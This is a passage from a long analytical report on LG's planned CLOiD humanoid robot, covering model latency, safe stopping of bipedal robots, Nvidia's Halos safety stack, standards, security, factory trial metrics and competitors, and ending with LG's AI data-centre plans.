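|---|---|---|---|
| One balance correction, at 200 a second | 5 ms at most | 2.5 mm | Must be on the robot |
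| GR00T N1.7, optimised | 40 ms | 2 cm | Jetson AGX Thor developer kit |
| GR00T 2 Turbo | 124 ms | 6 cm | Jetson Thor in a Unitree G1 |
| GR00T N1.7, before optimisation | 126 ms | 6 cm | Jetson AGX Thor developer kit |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.56 s | 9.3 m | Not given; the robot was simulated |

Balancing needs little computing. 机器之心's *超越SONIC！人形机器人“小脑”的GPT时刻来了，还有史上最大动捕数据，整整20亿帧* (2026) reports that a whole-body controller from the Chinese robot maker Galbot takes 0.39 milliseconds per calculation. That would leave more than 4.5 of the 5 milliseconds for reading the sensors and driving the motors.

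At least the light version of GR00T 2, Turbo, runs on Jetson Thor, as 易 reports that it runs directly on the G1's onboard computer. This doesn't show that the full-size GR00T 2 would be fast enough there. GPT-6 Astra's time isn't directly comparable with the others because it comes from the simulated RoboLab-120 test.

The N1.7 result is encouraging for LG because engineers cut the time by two thirds on the same computer by changing only the software. They stored most of the model's numbers in four or eight bits. They also had the software process some of the image information once and reuse it, since the camera image stays the same through all four steps from noise to movement. Jetson AI Lab reports no measurable loss in task success.

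The test used one camera and the computer's highest power setting. CLOiD will probably need more cameras, which would slow the model down, and that power setting would drain its battery faster. It is unclear whether Nvidia had already optimised Turbo in the same way, and therefore how much faster Turbo could get.

### How predicting ahead hides the delay

Each prediction takes 124 milliseconds, so a robot that waited for each one would either move in jerks or move its hand 6 cm on out-of-date instructions. GR00T models predict actions in chunks, so the robot can avoid this by carrying out one chunk while the computer predicts the next.

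If the camera takes a picture at time zero, the first chunk of actions is ready 124 milliseconds later, and the software skips the actions meant for moments that have already passed. The camera then takes a second picture, but the chunk based on it won't be ready until 248 milliseconds. The first chunk therefore has to cover 248 milliseconds, which is 30 actions at 120 a second. GR00T N1's chunks of 16 would be too short. With a model as fast as the optimised N1.7, ten actions would be enough.

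This makes the movement smooth, but the robot still reacts late. If a child reaches towards the rack just after the camera has taken a picture, the child's hand first appears in the next picture, 124 milliseconds later, and affects the movement only after another 124 milliseconds. By then the robot's hand has moved 12 cm, and someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second has come 40 cm closer.

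People's safety can't depend on the model that folds the towels, because it is too slow and fails too often. GR00T 2 failed in 5% of attempts on new tasks even after five demonstrations, a rate that is tolerable for folding towels but far too high for avoiding a toddler. Robots need a separate safety function that is simpler and faster than the model and can override it.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

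A fixed industrial arm is easy to stop in an emergency. Pressing the red button cuts power to the motors, and brakes clamp the joints. The arm stays in place because it is bolted to the floor. A wheeled CLOiD is nearly as easy to stop, although its arms need brakes or some other way to keep from dropping.

When a two-legged robot loses power, its knees fold. If its joints lock instead, it topples as soon as its weight is not over its feet, which is often the case in the middle of a step. If a stiff robot 1.5 m tall tips over like a pole, its head hits the floor at about 6.6 metres a second, or 24 km/h.

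ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, limits the steady force a robot may put on an adult's chest to 140 newtons. A 60 kg robot weighs 588 newtons, so one lying on a person after an impact could press with about four times that force even if its motors weren't moving.

It is better to stop a biped in stages. The robot freezes its arms, brings its feet under it, lowers itself into a kneeling or sitting position and only then cuts the power. This takes perhaps a second or two and requires a working battery, sensors and controller. If one of those caused the emergency, the robot needs a backup. Engineers can give the balance controller its own processor and power supply, or wire each motor to resist turning when the power fails, so that the robot sinks instead of dropping.

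If the robot has trapped someone's arm, that person wants the motors off immediately, but a controlled stop keeps them on, so no single stop button suits every emergency. LG has not explained how its bipedal robot will stop, so there is no basis yet for assuming that a power-off switch makes it safe.

A robot that stops slowly also needs more clear floor space. Suppose a biped walks at 1 metre a second and needs 0.1 seconds to detect a person, then one second to stop. It travels 0.6 m in that time, while a person walking towards it covers 1.8 m, so they must start at least 2.4 m apart to avoid colliding. A wheeled robot that stops in 0.3 seconds from the same speed needs 0.9 m. Few kitchens have 2.4 m to spare, so a biped at home would have to walk much more slowly whenever anyone is near.

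### What Halos for Robotics contains

LG says it is building the humanoid with Halos for Robotics, which it calls "the industry's first full-stack comprehensive safety system for robotics". This is the companies' own description. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* uses almost the same words, and the trade press, including James's *Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI* (2026), attributes them to Nvidia. "Full-stack" means that Nvidia offers something at every level from the chip to the inspection, but it doesn't guarantee that a robot with Halos is safe.

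The bottom layer is the IGX Thor computer. It has the same computing rate and memory as the best Jetson Thor, plus a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections. If the main processor crashes, the island can still send a stop signal. NVIDIA describes it as "SIL 3 capable". SIL 3 is the second-highest of four levels in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. For a safety function in constant use, it permits less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. "Capable" means that a manufacturer can use the part in a system that reaches this level, but using the part doesn't by itself bring the robot to that level. A companion part, the Holoscan Sensor Bridge, links sensors and motors to the computer and can detect corrupted signals.

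Halos Core, the operating system, sits above this. In its stricter version, the AI runs in one isolated compartment under Linux, and the safety functions run in another under QNX, an operating system long used in certified products. The safety functions should therefore keep running if GR00T crashes.

The third layer consists of sample applications. The most developed one, Outside-In Safety, uses cameras mounted around a workplace:

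1. Software tracks people and machines across all the cameras.
2. A monitor checks whether the images are still reliable, for example whether a lamp has failed or something is blocking a lens.
3. Another program combines the views and discards reports that arrive too late.
4. A program on the safety island tells the machine to stop, slow down or work at full speed.

In Nvidia's example, a driverless forklift loads a trailer. Its own sensors tend to mistake the trailer walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When the cameras show that nobody is nearby, the system temporarily switches off these onboard restrictions, then restores them as soon as someone enters or the images become unreliable. This is a sensible design for a forklift, which stays upright when it receives a stop signal. A biped may fall, and Halos can't prevent that. Halos can help determine when LG's robot should stop, but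 LG has to work out how to stop it safely.

The last layer is an inspection lab run by Nvidia and accredited by the American body ANAB. The lab checks whether a robot maker's design puts the Halos parts together correctly and issues a certificate for that. The maker then takes this certificate to an outside agency, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides whether to certify the whole system. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* also describes the lab as support for third-party certification. Leaving the main decision to an outside agency is reasonable, because Nvidia has an obvious interest in passing products that contain its own parts.

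### What outsiders have certified, and what LG still has to do

NVIDIA's safety certificates cover less than its marketing suggests. The company says that two German testing companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, have confirmed that its development work meets safety standards for cars and robots. It describes Halos Core as certified to automotive standards, but the robotics version is still in early access. TÜV Rheinland also inspected the forklift example, but only as a safety concept. For IGX Thor, NVIDIA tells customers to check the current certificates for their exact configuration.

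LG's plans also contain a mismatch, because LG named Jetson Thor as the humanoid's computer, while Nvidia runs Halos on IGX Thor. 智东西 reports that, of the two T3000 modules, the IGX version adds functional safety and runs Halos. LG could switch to an IGX module, add one as a second computer, or use only some parts of Halos. It hasn't said which, and the choice matters because a Jetson on its own lacks the functional safety that Nvidia sells with IGX.

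The German company Agile Robots is in a similar position. It is launching a humanoid with GR00T and Jetson Thor in early 2027, and *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) describes its integration of Halos as still "planned". The American company Agility seems to be the most advanced user. It is building IGX Thor and Halos into the system its Digit humanoid uses to detect people, and is having the lab inspect Digit before seeking final certification. Nvidia did not name LG among the lab's members at the launch, though its list was incomplete.

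Even if LG used every part of Halos, it would still have to decide how fast the robot may move near people, how hard its hands may press, how it falls, and what it does with a hot pan when someone trips over the robot. LG would then have to prove that all this works. The model could also mistake a sleeping child for a pile of laundry, even if the computer running it worked perfectly. Engineers have decades of practice estimating how often chips fail, but much less estimating how often neural networks are wrong. The standard meant to help with this, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still unfinished when Nvidia launched Halos.

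### Which standards apply

Safety standards for robots come mostly from ISO, the international standards body. They are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them, but certification agencies test against them and courts often treat them as a measure of reasonable care.

| Standard | Scope | Status | Use for a bipedal CLOiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots, and the workplaces built around them | Current edition from 2025 | Arms and hands in a factory |
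| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | Edition from 2014; ISO has been preparing a broader one for service robots | Closest fit for a home |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively, on legs or wheels | In development | Walking and falling in a factory |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 and added cybersecurity requirements. But it was written for machines that stay put when the power goes off. ISO 25785-1 should cover machines that don't. NVIDIA still listed itself as an active contributor to that standard in mid-2026, so LG can't yet build to a final text.

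Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will not cover the homes LG is targeting, because it is a standard for industrial robots. A two-legged household robot would fall under ISO 13482, which ISO published in 2014, when nobody was close to selling one. LG should probably borrow the balance requirements from ISO 25785-1, but they will be written for industrial workplaces.

### From trained staff to children

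A factory manager can adapt the site to the robot by marking out a zone, mounting cameras above it, training the staff, sending home those who ignore the rules, and having the floor fixed if the robot keeps falling over at one spot. Everyone present is an adult who knows the robot is there.

None of that carries over to a home. Children will hang from the robot's arm, pets sleep in doorways, and visitors have had no training. Owners are unlikely to install ceiling cameras in every room, so Outside-In Safety is of little use. The contact limits are also a problem because they are for adult workers. A three-year-old is under a metre tall, so the child's head is about level with the robot's hands.

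A good safety record in Tennessee would therefore be weak evidence that the robot is safe in a living room, because it would come from wheeled robots working among trained adults. In moving to homes, LG would change the robot, the people and the building at once. A more careful route would be to put the legged version in a factory first, then in homes without children.

Liability also differs between factories and homes. The Next Web's *LG’s humanoid robot arrives in 2027, running Nvidia’s Isaac GR00T* (2026) calls humanoids sharing floor space with people "the liability question the industry has never answered". In an American factory, workers' compensation generally pays injured employees without proof of fault and limits their right to sue the employer. A family has no such scheme and would have to show that the robot was defective, while LG, Nvidia and the supplier of a failed part could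 each blame the others. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new liability rules that treat software as a product, which should make claims over faulty models easier there.

### Security and privacy

Someone who takes over a laptop can steal files. Someone who takes over a humanoid also gets cameras, microphones and a pair of arms.

In *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre examined the Unitree G1, the humanoid that Nvidia used for GR00T 2 Turbo. The G1 is connected to Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, and all units shared the same encryption keys. An attacker within Bluetooth range could hide a command in the Wi-Fi name or password, and the robot would execute it with full control of its computer. The researchers also found that the G1 sent sensor and status data to servers in China every five minutes without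 telling its operator. In September 2025, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems.

The flaws were Unitree's, so they don't show that CLOiD is insecure. They were also basic mistakes that a competent outside review catches. LG's products have had security flaws too. In 2017 the security company Check Point found that attackers could take over accounts in LG's smart-home app and watch through the camera of a Hom-Bot robot vacuum. LG fixed the flaw. Because CLOiD works with LG's connected appliances, a weakness in an oven or an app could again give attackers a way into a device with a camera, in this case a robot that also has hands.

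Running the model on Jetson Thor helps with privacy because the robot can fold towels without sending images out of the house. LG decides whether the images stay there, and it wants as much training data as it can get. Recordings of failures in real homes would be among the most valuable data it could collect, but they would show people's bedrooms. LG should ask owners before uploading any of this data and let the robot work normally if they refuse.

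A safety island, if LG's robot has one, can limit the damage from an attack as well as from a crash. If the island enforces the limits on speed and force, and the main computer can't change them, an intruder who controls GR00T still can't make the arm swing at full strength. This works only if LG prevents ordinary Wi-Fi updates from changing the island's software.

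## Testing the robot at work and judging it on stage

CLOiD's only reported workplace so far is LG's washing-machine plant in Clarksville, Tennessee. Nam (2026), in *LG Electronics' Tennessee plant tops 10 mil. units in cumulative production*, reports that LG has been testing the robot there since August 2026, having it carry the top panels of washing machines and line up and load drain pumps. LG calls this proof-of-concept testing, so for now it is finding out whether CLOiD can do the work. 진 (2026), in *LG 테네시 공장, 세탁기 1000만대 생산…휴머노이드 '클로이드'도 투입*, calls the robot a "mobile humanoid", which fits the wheeled version.

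As of 5 December, LG had published no success rate, working speed or count of human interventions from the trial. It also had not disclosed how many robots take part or how many hours they work.

The trial may also be less advanced than "since August" suggests. In mid-August, LG was promising to have CLOiD on the line by the end of the year, and in mid-November Nam described the deployment as recent. Engineers usually spend the first weeks of such a trial on mapping, safety checks and new demonstrations, so even if CLOiD had been on site for three months, it could have spent much less time than that handling parts.

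### A plant with little easy work left

LG's Clarksville factory can make 1.55 million washing machines and 700,000 dryers a year. 황 (2026), in *LG전자 美 테네시 공장, 누적 생산 1000만대 돌파*, puts its automation rate at about 70%, and Nam reports that no other LG Electronics factory has a higher rate. Assembly Magazine counts 200 mobile robots, 130 fixed robots and more than 900 people, some of whom still drive screws by hand.

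CLOiD therefore has to compete with other machines as well as with people. A fixed arm can lift the same panel from the same spot all day, faster than any humanoid, and a mobile robot can carry a stack of panels across the hall without fingers. A humanoid makes sense for work that suits neither, such as taking parts out of a box where they lie in different positions.

Handling drain pumps is a better test of CLOiD than carrying panels. A drain pump is a lumpy part with a motor and hose connections sticking out, so the robot has to recognise which way the pump is facing and turn it before setting it down. If CLOiD can only carry panels, LG could probably do the job with cheaper equipment.

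The robot that hangs panels on a paint line, which LG described in a talk on 25 November, is a separate project. 권 does not connect it with Clarksville or CLOiD, so its success wouldn't count as a result of the Tennessee trial.

In the same talk, the head of LG's production engineering institute said that LG was still preparing to test CLOiD on picking up bags and similar items in factories. CLOiD has been in a factory since August, so this modest next step suggests that its range of factory jobs is still narrow.

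### What LG would have to measure

A success rate means little until LG defines success. Under a strict definition, the robot would have to put the part in the right place, undamaged and on time, without anyone's help. A looser definition could also count parts that arrive scratched or that a worker nudged into position.

Even a high success rate leaves many failures at this scale. The plant makes 1.55 million washing machines a year, or 6,200 a day assuming 250 working days, and each has one top panel. If robots handled all the panels, they would fail 62 times a day at a 99% success rate and about six times a day at 99.9%.

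Actual output may be lower. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *LG Electronics Welcomed into TDEC's Green Star Partnership* (2026) puts it at about 6,000 washing machines and dryers a day combined. If washing machines make up the same share of output as they do of capacity, the plant makes about 4,100 of them a day, and a 99% success rate would mean about 41 failures a day.

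Errors also add up within a job. If CLOiD loads each drain pump correctly 99% of the time, it will fill a tray of 20 without a mistake only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

Cycle time, the time the robot needs for one complete repetition, determines how many robots the job takes. Assembly Magazine reports that the plant makes an appliance every 11 seconds. At that pace, 6,000 units take just over 18 hours, so the two published figures are consistent. If the plant made 6,200 washing machines in the same time, it would need a top panel every 10.6 seconds. If each robot took a minute per panel, LG would need six.

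The number of interventions shows how much human work is left. At one panel every 30 seconds, a robot with a 99% success rate needs help about every 50 minutes. Even at 99.9%, it would have only a 38% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift of 960 panels without a failure. LG should also count remote help, because people on the factory floor can't see when an operator in another building takes over for ten seconds.

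Breakdowns need to be counted separately from errors such as dropped panels, because a dropped panel delays work by a few minutes, while a worn-out wrist actuator can put a robot out of action for a day. If ten robots each worked 16 hours a day and broke down every 500 hours on average, the plant would have a breakdown about every three days. The average time between breakdowns would be the most useful figure for anyone thinking of buying AXIUM actuators, and LG will need many months to measure it.

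### Cost against people and ordinary machines

LG has not announced a price for CLOiD, so this calculation assumes $60,000, plus 10% a year for maintenance. Over three years of 16-hour working days, the robot would cost $6.50 an hour. Suppose it takes 30 seconds per part and a person takes 15, so that two hours of the robot's work replace one hour of a person's. Suppose also that each failure takes up three minutes of a worker's time, and that a worker costs $30 an hour.

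| Success rate | Average time between failures | Cost of help per robot-hour | Cost of replacing one hour of a person's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 minutes | $9.00 | $31.00 |
| 99% | 50 minutes | $1.80 | $16.60 |
| 99.9% | 8.3 hours | $0.18 | $13.36 |

At 95% success, the robot costs slightly more than the person it replaces. Reliability can matter more than the purchase price. By the same method, a $120,000 robot with 99.9% success would cost $26.36, less than the $60,000 robot with 95% success.

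CLOiD faces a harder comparison with ordinary automation. The head of LG's production engineering institute said that automating mixed jobs, such as feeding parts and handling empty boxes, used to cost several hundred million won and now costs 60 to 70 million won, or roughly $39,000 to $46,000. His engineers lower the cost by combining only the functions a job needs instead of copying the human body. For example, they put an arm and sensors on a mobile robot that finds and collects waste bags. LG therefore already has an apparently cheaper machine for the kind of work it is preparing to give CLOiD.

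A humanoid could still be cheaper where no single job takes all day. If three jobs each take a few hours, three separate installations at $43,000 each would cost $129,000 and stand idle most of the time. One CLOiD that could switch between the jobs would cost less at $60,000, or even at $120,000. To show this advantage, LG would have to test how quickly and reliably the same robot changes from panels to pumps and back.

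### How long a trial has to run

Suppose LG wants to show that CLOiD fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of completing *n* attempts without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 attempts. So 3,000 attempts without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

One failure during the test raises the number of attempts needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. The robot's true failure rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At 0.05%, half the limit, it would get through 3,000 attempts without a failure only 22% of the time.

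A robot that carries one panel every 30 seconds makes 3,000 attempts in 25 hours. At only 50 panels a day, it would need 60 working days, or about three months. LG may therefore already have enough attempts to publish a meaningful figure, unless its robots work only occasionally.

The attempts also have to include the plant's normal variation. Handling three thousand panels of one model in one week under the same lamps would show only that the robot can do that job in those conditions. A convincing trial would spread the attempts over several models, shifts and suppliers' batches. LG would also have to set the rules for counting before it saw the results.

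### What other factories have published

When Google DeepMind launched a new robot model in November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*), it reported a 96% success rate for a humanoid on Mercedes-Benz production lines. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) places the trial in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed. One Google model kept track of the workflow while another moved the arms and hands.

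This was real work on production lines, but still a proof of concept. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran. The number of attempts matters because a robot that succeeded 24 times out of 25 could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 80%, while one that succeeded 480 times out of 500, also 96%, is unlikely to have a rate below 94%. At Clarksville's full capacity, a 4% failure rate would mean 248 failures a day.

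Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of further training had improved performance noticeably and that it fell only slightly when the robot moved to the Mercedes line. If he is right, that is encouraging for LG, which is counting on a similar move from its mock-up in Seoul to the plant in Tennessee. But the same Google model does much worse on some other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. A good result with top panels would therefore be weak evidence of how well CLOiD handles pumps, and weaker still for laundry.

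Siemens reported a lower success rate than Google's 96%, but its figures are more useful because they let readers work out how often the robot failed over time. At its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, a wheeled robot from the British start-up Humanoid moved plastic crates by itself for more than eight hours. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens' Erlangen plant* (2026) reports 60 moves an hour and a success rate above 90%. That means about 480 moves in eight hours and fewer than 48 failures, or at most about one every ten minutes.

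BMW has the longest record. Torka's *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany* describes the carmaker's first humanoid pilot, in Spartanburg, South Carolina, as successfully completed. The American company Figure, which supplied the robots, reported in 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds. The pilot is especially relevant to LG because the parts were similar to top panels and the robots walked on legs.

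BMW chose a wheeled robot, Hexagon's AEON, for its next pilot, in Leipzig. The BMW Group says that AEON is 1.65 metres tall, weighs 60 kg and travels at up to 2.5 metres a second while bringing materials to the line. *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes* (Guyot, 2026) reports that Volvo has begun training AEON robots for its plant in Ghent, Belgium, and wants them in production by mid-2027. Siemens and LG are also testing wheeled robots, so the case for legs in a factory with flat floors looks weak. LG will have to explain what a bipedal CLOiD could do in Clarksville that the wheeled one can't.

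### How to judge the robot on stage

LG will present the bipedal CLOiD on 5 January. A stage demonstration can provide evidence if viewers know what to look for, but it can't replace a factory trial. The table applies five questions to the wheeled CLOiD's laundry folding at CES 2026.

| Question | Good evidence | CLOiD at CES 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot act by itself? | LG says that nobody controlled it, and it reacts to unplanned changes | Not clear from press accounts |
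| Were the objects new to it? | A visitor supplies the towel and puts it down anywhere | No sign of it |
| Was the speed real? | A clock or a moving person is in view | Yes, and it was slow |
| Was it live? | The audience sees the whole task without cuts | Yes |
| Did it recover from errors? | It drops something, notices and tries again | Not clear from press accounts |

LG deserves some credit for showing the robot live, because viewers could see how slow it was. The Korea Herald's *Samsung, LG to showcase humanoid robots at CES 2027 with different focus* (2026) mentions its "relatively slow movements" as one reason people now expect a much better version. Towels are also among the easiest laundry to fold, since they are flat, rectangular and hard to damage, so an inside-out shirt would have been a much better test.

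Teleoperation is the easiest thing to miss in a robot demonstration. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus humanoid folding a shirt, then added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. The operator's gloved hand kept appearing at the edge of the picture, so a careful viewer could have guessed. A teleoperated demonstration shows that the arms and fingers are good enough for the task, but it provides no evidence about the model meant to control them.

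A robot acting without an operator may also just be replaying movements that engineers recorded, which works as long as every object is in its place. If someone moves the towel 20 cm to the left, a robot replaying a recording reaches for the empty spot, while one that uses its cameras follows the towel. Presenters can run this test in five seconds, so it would be a bad sign if LG's never touched anything on the table.

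To judge the robot's walking, viewers can check whether a cable or frame holds it up and whether staff stay within catching distance. Walking across a flat stage would be weak evidence, since other companies already sell robots that can do it. Carrying a laundry basket over a door threshold would be more impressive, because the basket hides the floor from CLOiD's head cameras. The robot should also stand still for a few minutes to show whether its knees can bear the load without overheating.

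If LG mostly shows film of the robot in a furnished home, viewers will need to check whether the film has been sped up. Steam, pouring water and people in the background will look wrong if it has. Cuts are also a warning sign, since each one can hide a failed attempt.

LG expects about 1,000 guests at the presentation and will also stream it live, according to Nam and *LG to unveil bipedal humanoid robot CLOiD at CES 2027* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). One success on stage would show that the robot can do a task, but would give little evidence of how often it succeeds. LG's CES booth may be a better place to judge that. If CLOiD repeats a task there every half hour for eight hours a day, it will make 64 attempts over the show's four days. Someone who watched all 64 and saw no failures could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 5%.

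### Who is supposed to buy it

LG has named manufacturing and research as possible early markets for humanoids, but Yonhap expects it to keep presenting CLOiD as a home robot that extends its appliance business. The Korea Herald carried Yonhap's report on 4 December.

LG has sensible reasons for starting in factories. Korea's Electronic Times reported in June that LG was avoiding two problems with homes, the robot's immaturity and the burden of regulation, and hoped to commercialise it sooner. LG was then considering Korean factories, where CLOiD would start by transporting materials around the end of the year. The robot reached Tennessee before that. In January, Lyu had said people would see CLOiD outside the laboratory around 2027.

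Factories and homes also need different things from a robot. Speed matters less in a home because the robot can work while the owners are out. If CLOiD takes three minutes to fold a towel, it can still fold 20 in an hour. Failures are a bigger problem there, since a family has no technician to call over, and a robot that performs 100 separate actions a day with 99% success will get stuck about once a day. The Clarksville factory has staff who can clear a failure in minutes, but it can't wait three minutes for each part. CLOiD could therefore do well in one place and badly in the other, and a single success rate wouldn't show the difference.

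LG is the only known customer for CLOiD so far. This is a good way to start because LG can fix problems without angering a buyer and can send the recordings to its data factory in Seoul. But it is weak evidence of demand, since LG could keep robots in Clarksville at a loss for years for the data, while an outside manufacturer would send them back.

A paid order would be much stronger evidence, particularly one that depends on performance. GXO, an American logistics company, may take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots for its warehouses over four years (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). The plan depends on successful trials, so GXO could end up with far fewer. It would pay for the robots as a service instead of buying them. Under such contracts, the supplier usually bears more of the cost when a robot stands idle, so it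 has good reason to be honest about reliability. LG could offer the same terms in its first contracts if it trusts its test results.

### What rival humanoids have delivered

Announcements make Samsung, Hyundai, Unitree and LG look closer together than they are. The table compares what each had delivered by 5 December 2026.

| Company | Humanoid | What it has delivered | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|
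| LG | CLOiD | Wheeled robots on trial; an image of the bipedal version | LG's own plant and data factory |
| Samsung | Two models in development | A prototype demonstration to its board | None |
| Boston Dynamics (Hyundai) | Atlas | First commercial robots | Hyundai and Google DeepMind |
| Unitree | G1 and others | Thousands of robots | Mainly laboratories, universities and developers |

Samsung showed its prototype to its directors on 26 November. According to The Korea Herald, one of its models is fairly compact and meant for complex tasks, while the other is human-sized and can exert more force. An unnamed company official said that both could appear at CES 2027. LG is ahead of Samsung in one important respect, because its robot already handles parts in a working plant. Neither company has yet shown the public a working legged robot.

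Boston Dynamics is much further along. It has spent more than a decade on bipedal robots, and the current Atlas can lift 50 kg. Like LG, it has a first customer with close ties to the company, since its owner, Hyundai, is taking much of the first year's production. Google DeepMind's order is better evidence of outside demand, although a research laboratory doesn't need a robot that can work three shifts.

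Unitree, a Chinese company, leads in humanoid shipments. It said it shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, and The Next Web reports that it has been outselling Tesla. Its small models cost roughly $15,000, which a university department can afford. These sales show that Unitree can build walking robots cheaply and in volume, but they don't show that the robots do useful work, because many buyers want a machine to experiment on.

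LG would therefore face a cheap, well-known competitor in the research market. In manufacturing, it would compete with Atlas and the wheeled robots that carmakers are already trying out. LG has a clear advantage only in its own factories.

### Nvidia's other customers

LG's partnership with Nvidia gives it little advantage over these competitors, because Nvidia sells the same technology to many of them. The Next Web writes that Nvidia "is not backing a winner in humanoids". Rojas lists ABB Robotics, KUKA, NEURA Robotics, Universal Robots, Hexagon and Humanoid among the European companies building on Nvidia's robotics platform. Hexagon has already put its AEON robots into BMW and Volvo factories, and Humanoid has put a robot into a Siemens factory, but LG hasn't put its robot into another company's factory.

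In 2025, LG Electronics acquired a majority stake in Bear Robotics, an American maker of service robots. Bear is adapting GR00T for warehouse work, returns processing and other industrial jobs. Bear's engineers could pass on useful experience to the CLOiD team, though LG has not announced any such plan.

Nvidia also competes with LG indirectly through its reference humanoid, the Unitree-based design for university research. In October, Nvidia extended the range to industrial partners, including Agile Robots, whose Agile ONE SN humanoid is due in early 2027 and is meant for developers and researchers.

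LG expects research to be one of the first two markets to develop. A laboratory that wants to work with GR00T next spring may be able to choose between Unitree's hardware, Agile ONE SN and perhaps a bipedal CLOiD, all with similar Nvidia software. Researchers would have little reason to choose CLOiD for its computer or model, so they would compare the robots' hands, joints and prices.

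## The data centres LG plans to build with Nvidia

LG wants to use an AI factory, Nvidia's term for an AI data centre, to train its own robot foundation model and to produce a finished data-centre design that it can sell to other companies. The sales plan probably explains the project's size better than the robots do, because training robot models likely needs only a small part of the computing LG has announced.

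### What August added to the June plans

In June, Huang wrote that Nvidia and LG were building an AI factory for robotics, autonomous driving, data-centre technology and a cloud service that rents out GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. She gave no location, size or date.

The August memorandum covers two sites. LG plans to build a first reference site in the first half of 2027 with Nvidia's Vera Rubin computers, and to test its own cooling, power and IT equipment there. By the first half of 2028 it plans to build an 80-megawatt (MW) AI factory in Cheonan, a city south of Seoul. As of 5 December, LG had not announced a cost, a building contract or a start of construction for Cheonan.

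LG has not said where the first site will be. A data centre LG Uplus is building in Paju, north of Seoul, would fit the schedule. Edaily reports that its first building is due in May 2027 and will be ready for servers that rely entirely on liquid cooling, such as Vera Rubin. But customers have already taken all the space in that building, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Paju AI data center at heart of LG U+'s $3.3 billion order*. Unless LG is one of those customers, it will have to find space elsewhere.

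### Nvidia's design and LG's parts

Both sites will follow DSX, Nvidia's reference design for AI data centres. DSX treats computing, networking, storage, power and cooling as one system, so builders don't have to work out how they fit together for each new site. Nvidia approves other companies' equipment as "DSX Ready" if it meets the design's requirements.

| Company | Contribution | Progress |
|---|---|---|
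| LG Electronics | Cooling equipment and factory-built modules | Nvidia approved its largest cooling unit in September |
| LG Energy Solution | Batteries | Nvidia approved a battery system in September |
| LG CNS | Design, construction and operation | Its data centre in Jakarta was almost finished in October |
| LG Uplus | Operation | Paju is under construction |
| LS Group (separate from LG) | Power equipment | No details yet |

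*LG chairman widens AI data center partnerships with Big Tech firms* (Nam, 2026) reports the approvals, which help LG in bidding but don't commit anyone to buy. LG Energy Solution is one of three approved battery suppliers. *LG전자, 엔비디아 '냉각 파트너' 됐다… MW급 AI 데이터센터 수주전 탄력* (김, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also listed LG Electronics as a "Preferred" partner for power and cooling.

The Jakarta project is the best evidence that LG can sell a whole data centre abroad. *LG, 韓 첫 해외 AI 데이터센터 준공 눈앞…'원LG' 결실* (서, 2026) describes it as the first order a Korean company has won to build an AI data centre overseas. The project is worth 100 billion won (about $66 million), which is small compared with Cheonan.

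LG calls its combined offer "One LG". A customer would have a single supplier responsible for making the cooling and power equipment work together, which should appeal to companies building their first AI data centre. The biggest technology companies have their own data-centre engineers and may prefer to buy chillers and batteries from different suppliers.

### Liquid cooling

A Vera Rubin rack is a cabinet about 60 cm wide, 1 m deep and 2 m high with 72 GPUs inside. Edaily puts its power consumption at about 200 kilowatts (kW), almost all of which becomes heat. Fans would have to blow almost 17 cubic metres of air a second through the cabinet to remove that heat if the air warmed by 10°C on the way, creating a 50 km/h wind across the front. Less than 5 litres of water a second would remove the same heat with the same rise in temperature.

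The heat leaves the building in three steps:

1. Coolant flows through cold plates, metal blocks that sit directly on the chips.
2. A coolant distribution unit pumps the coolant around, controls its temperature and pressure, and passes the heat to the building's own water.
3. Chillers cool that water and release the heat outdoors.

LG Electronics makes equipment for all three steps. Nvidia requires a DSX Ready distribution unit to handle at least 2.3 MW, and LG's handles 2.5 MW, enough for a row of 12 racks. LG CNS is also gaining experience with this kind of cooling at a data centre in Goyang, where it is working with Naver Cloud, according to Money Today's *LG CNS to Introduce 'Next-Generation Liquid Cooling' at Samseong Data Center* (2026).

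Liquid-cooled racks also need strong floors, so LG can't put its reference site in just any empty building. LG Uplus designed the floors at Paju to carry 2 tonnes per square metre, four to six times as much as a typical office floor.

### 800-volt direct current

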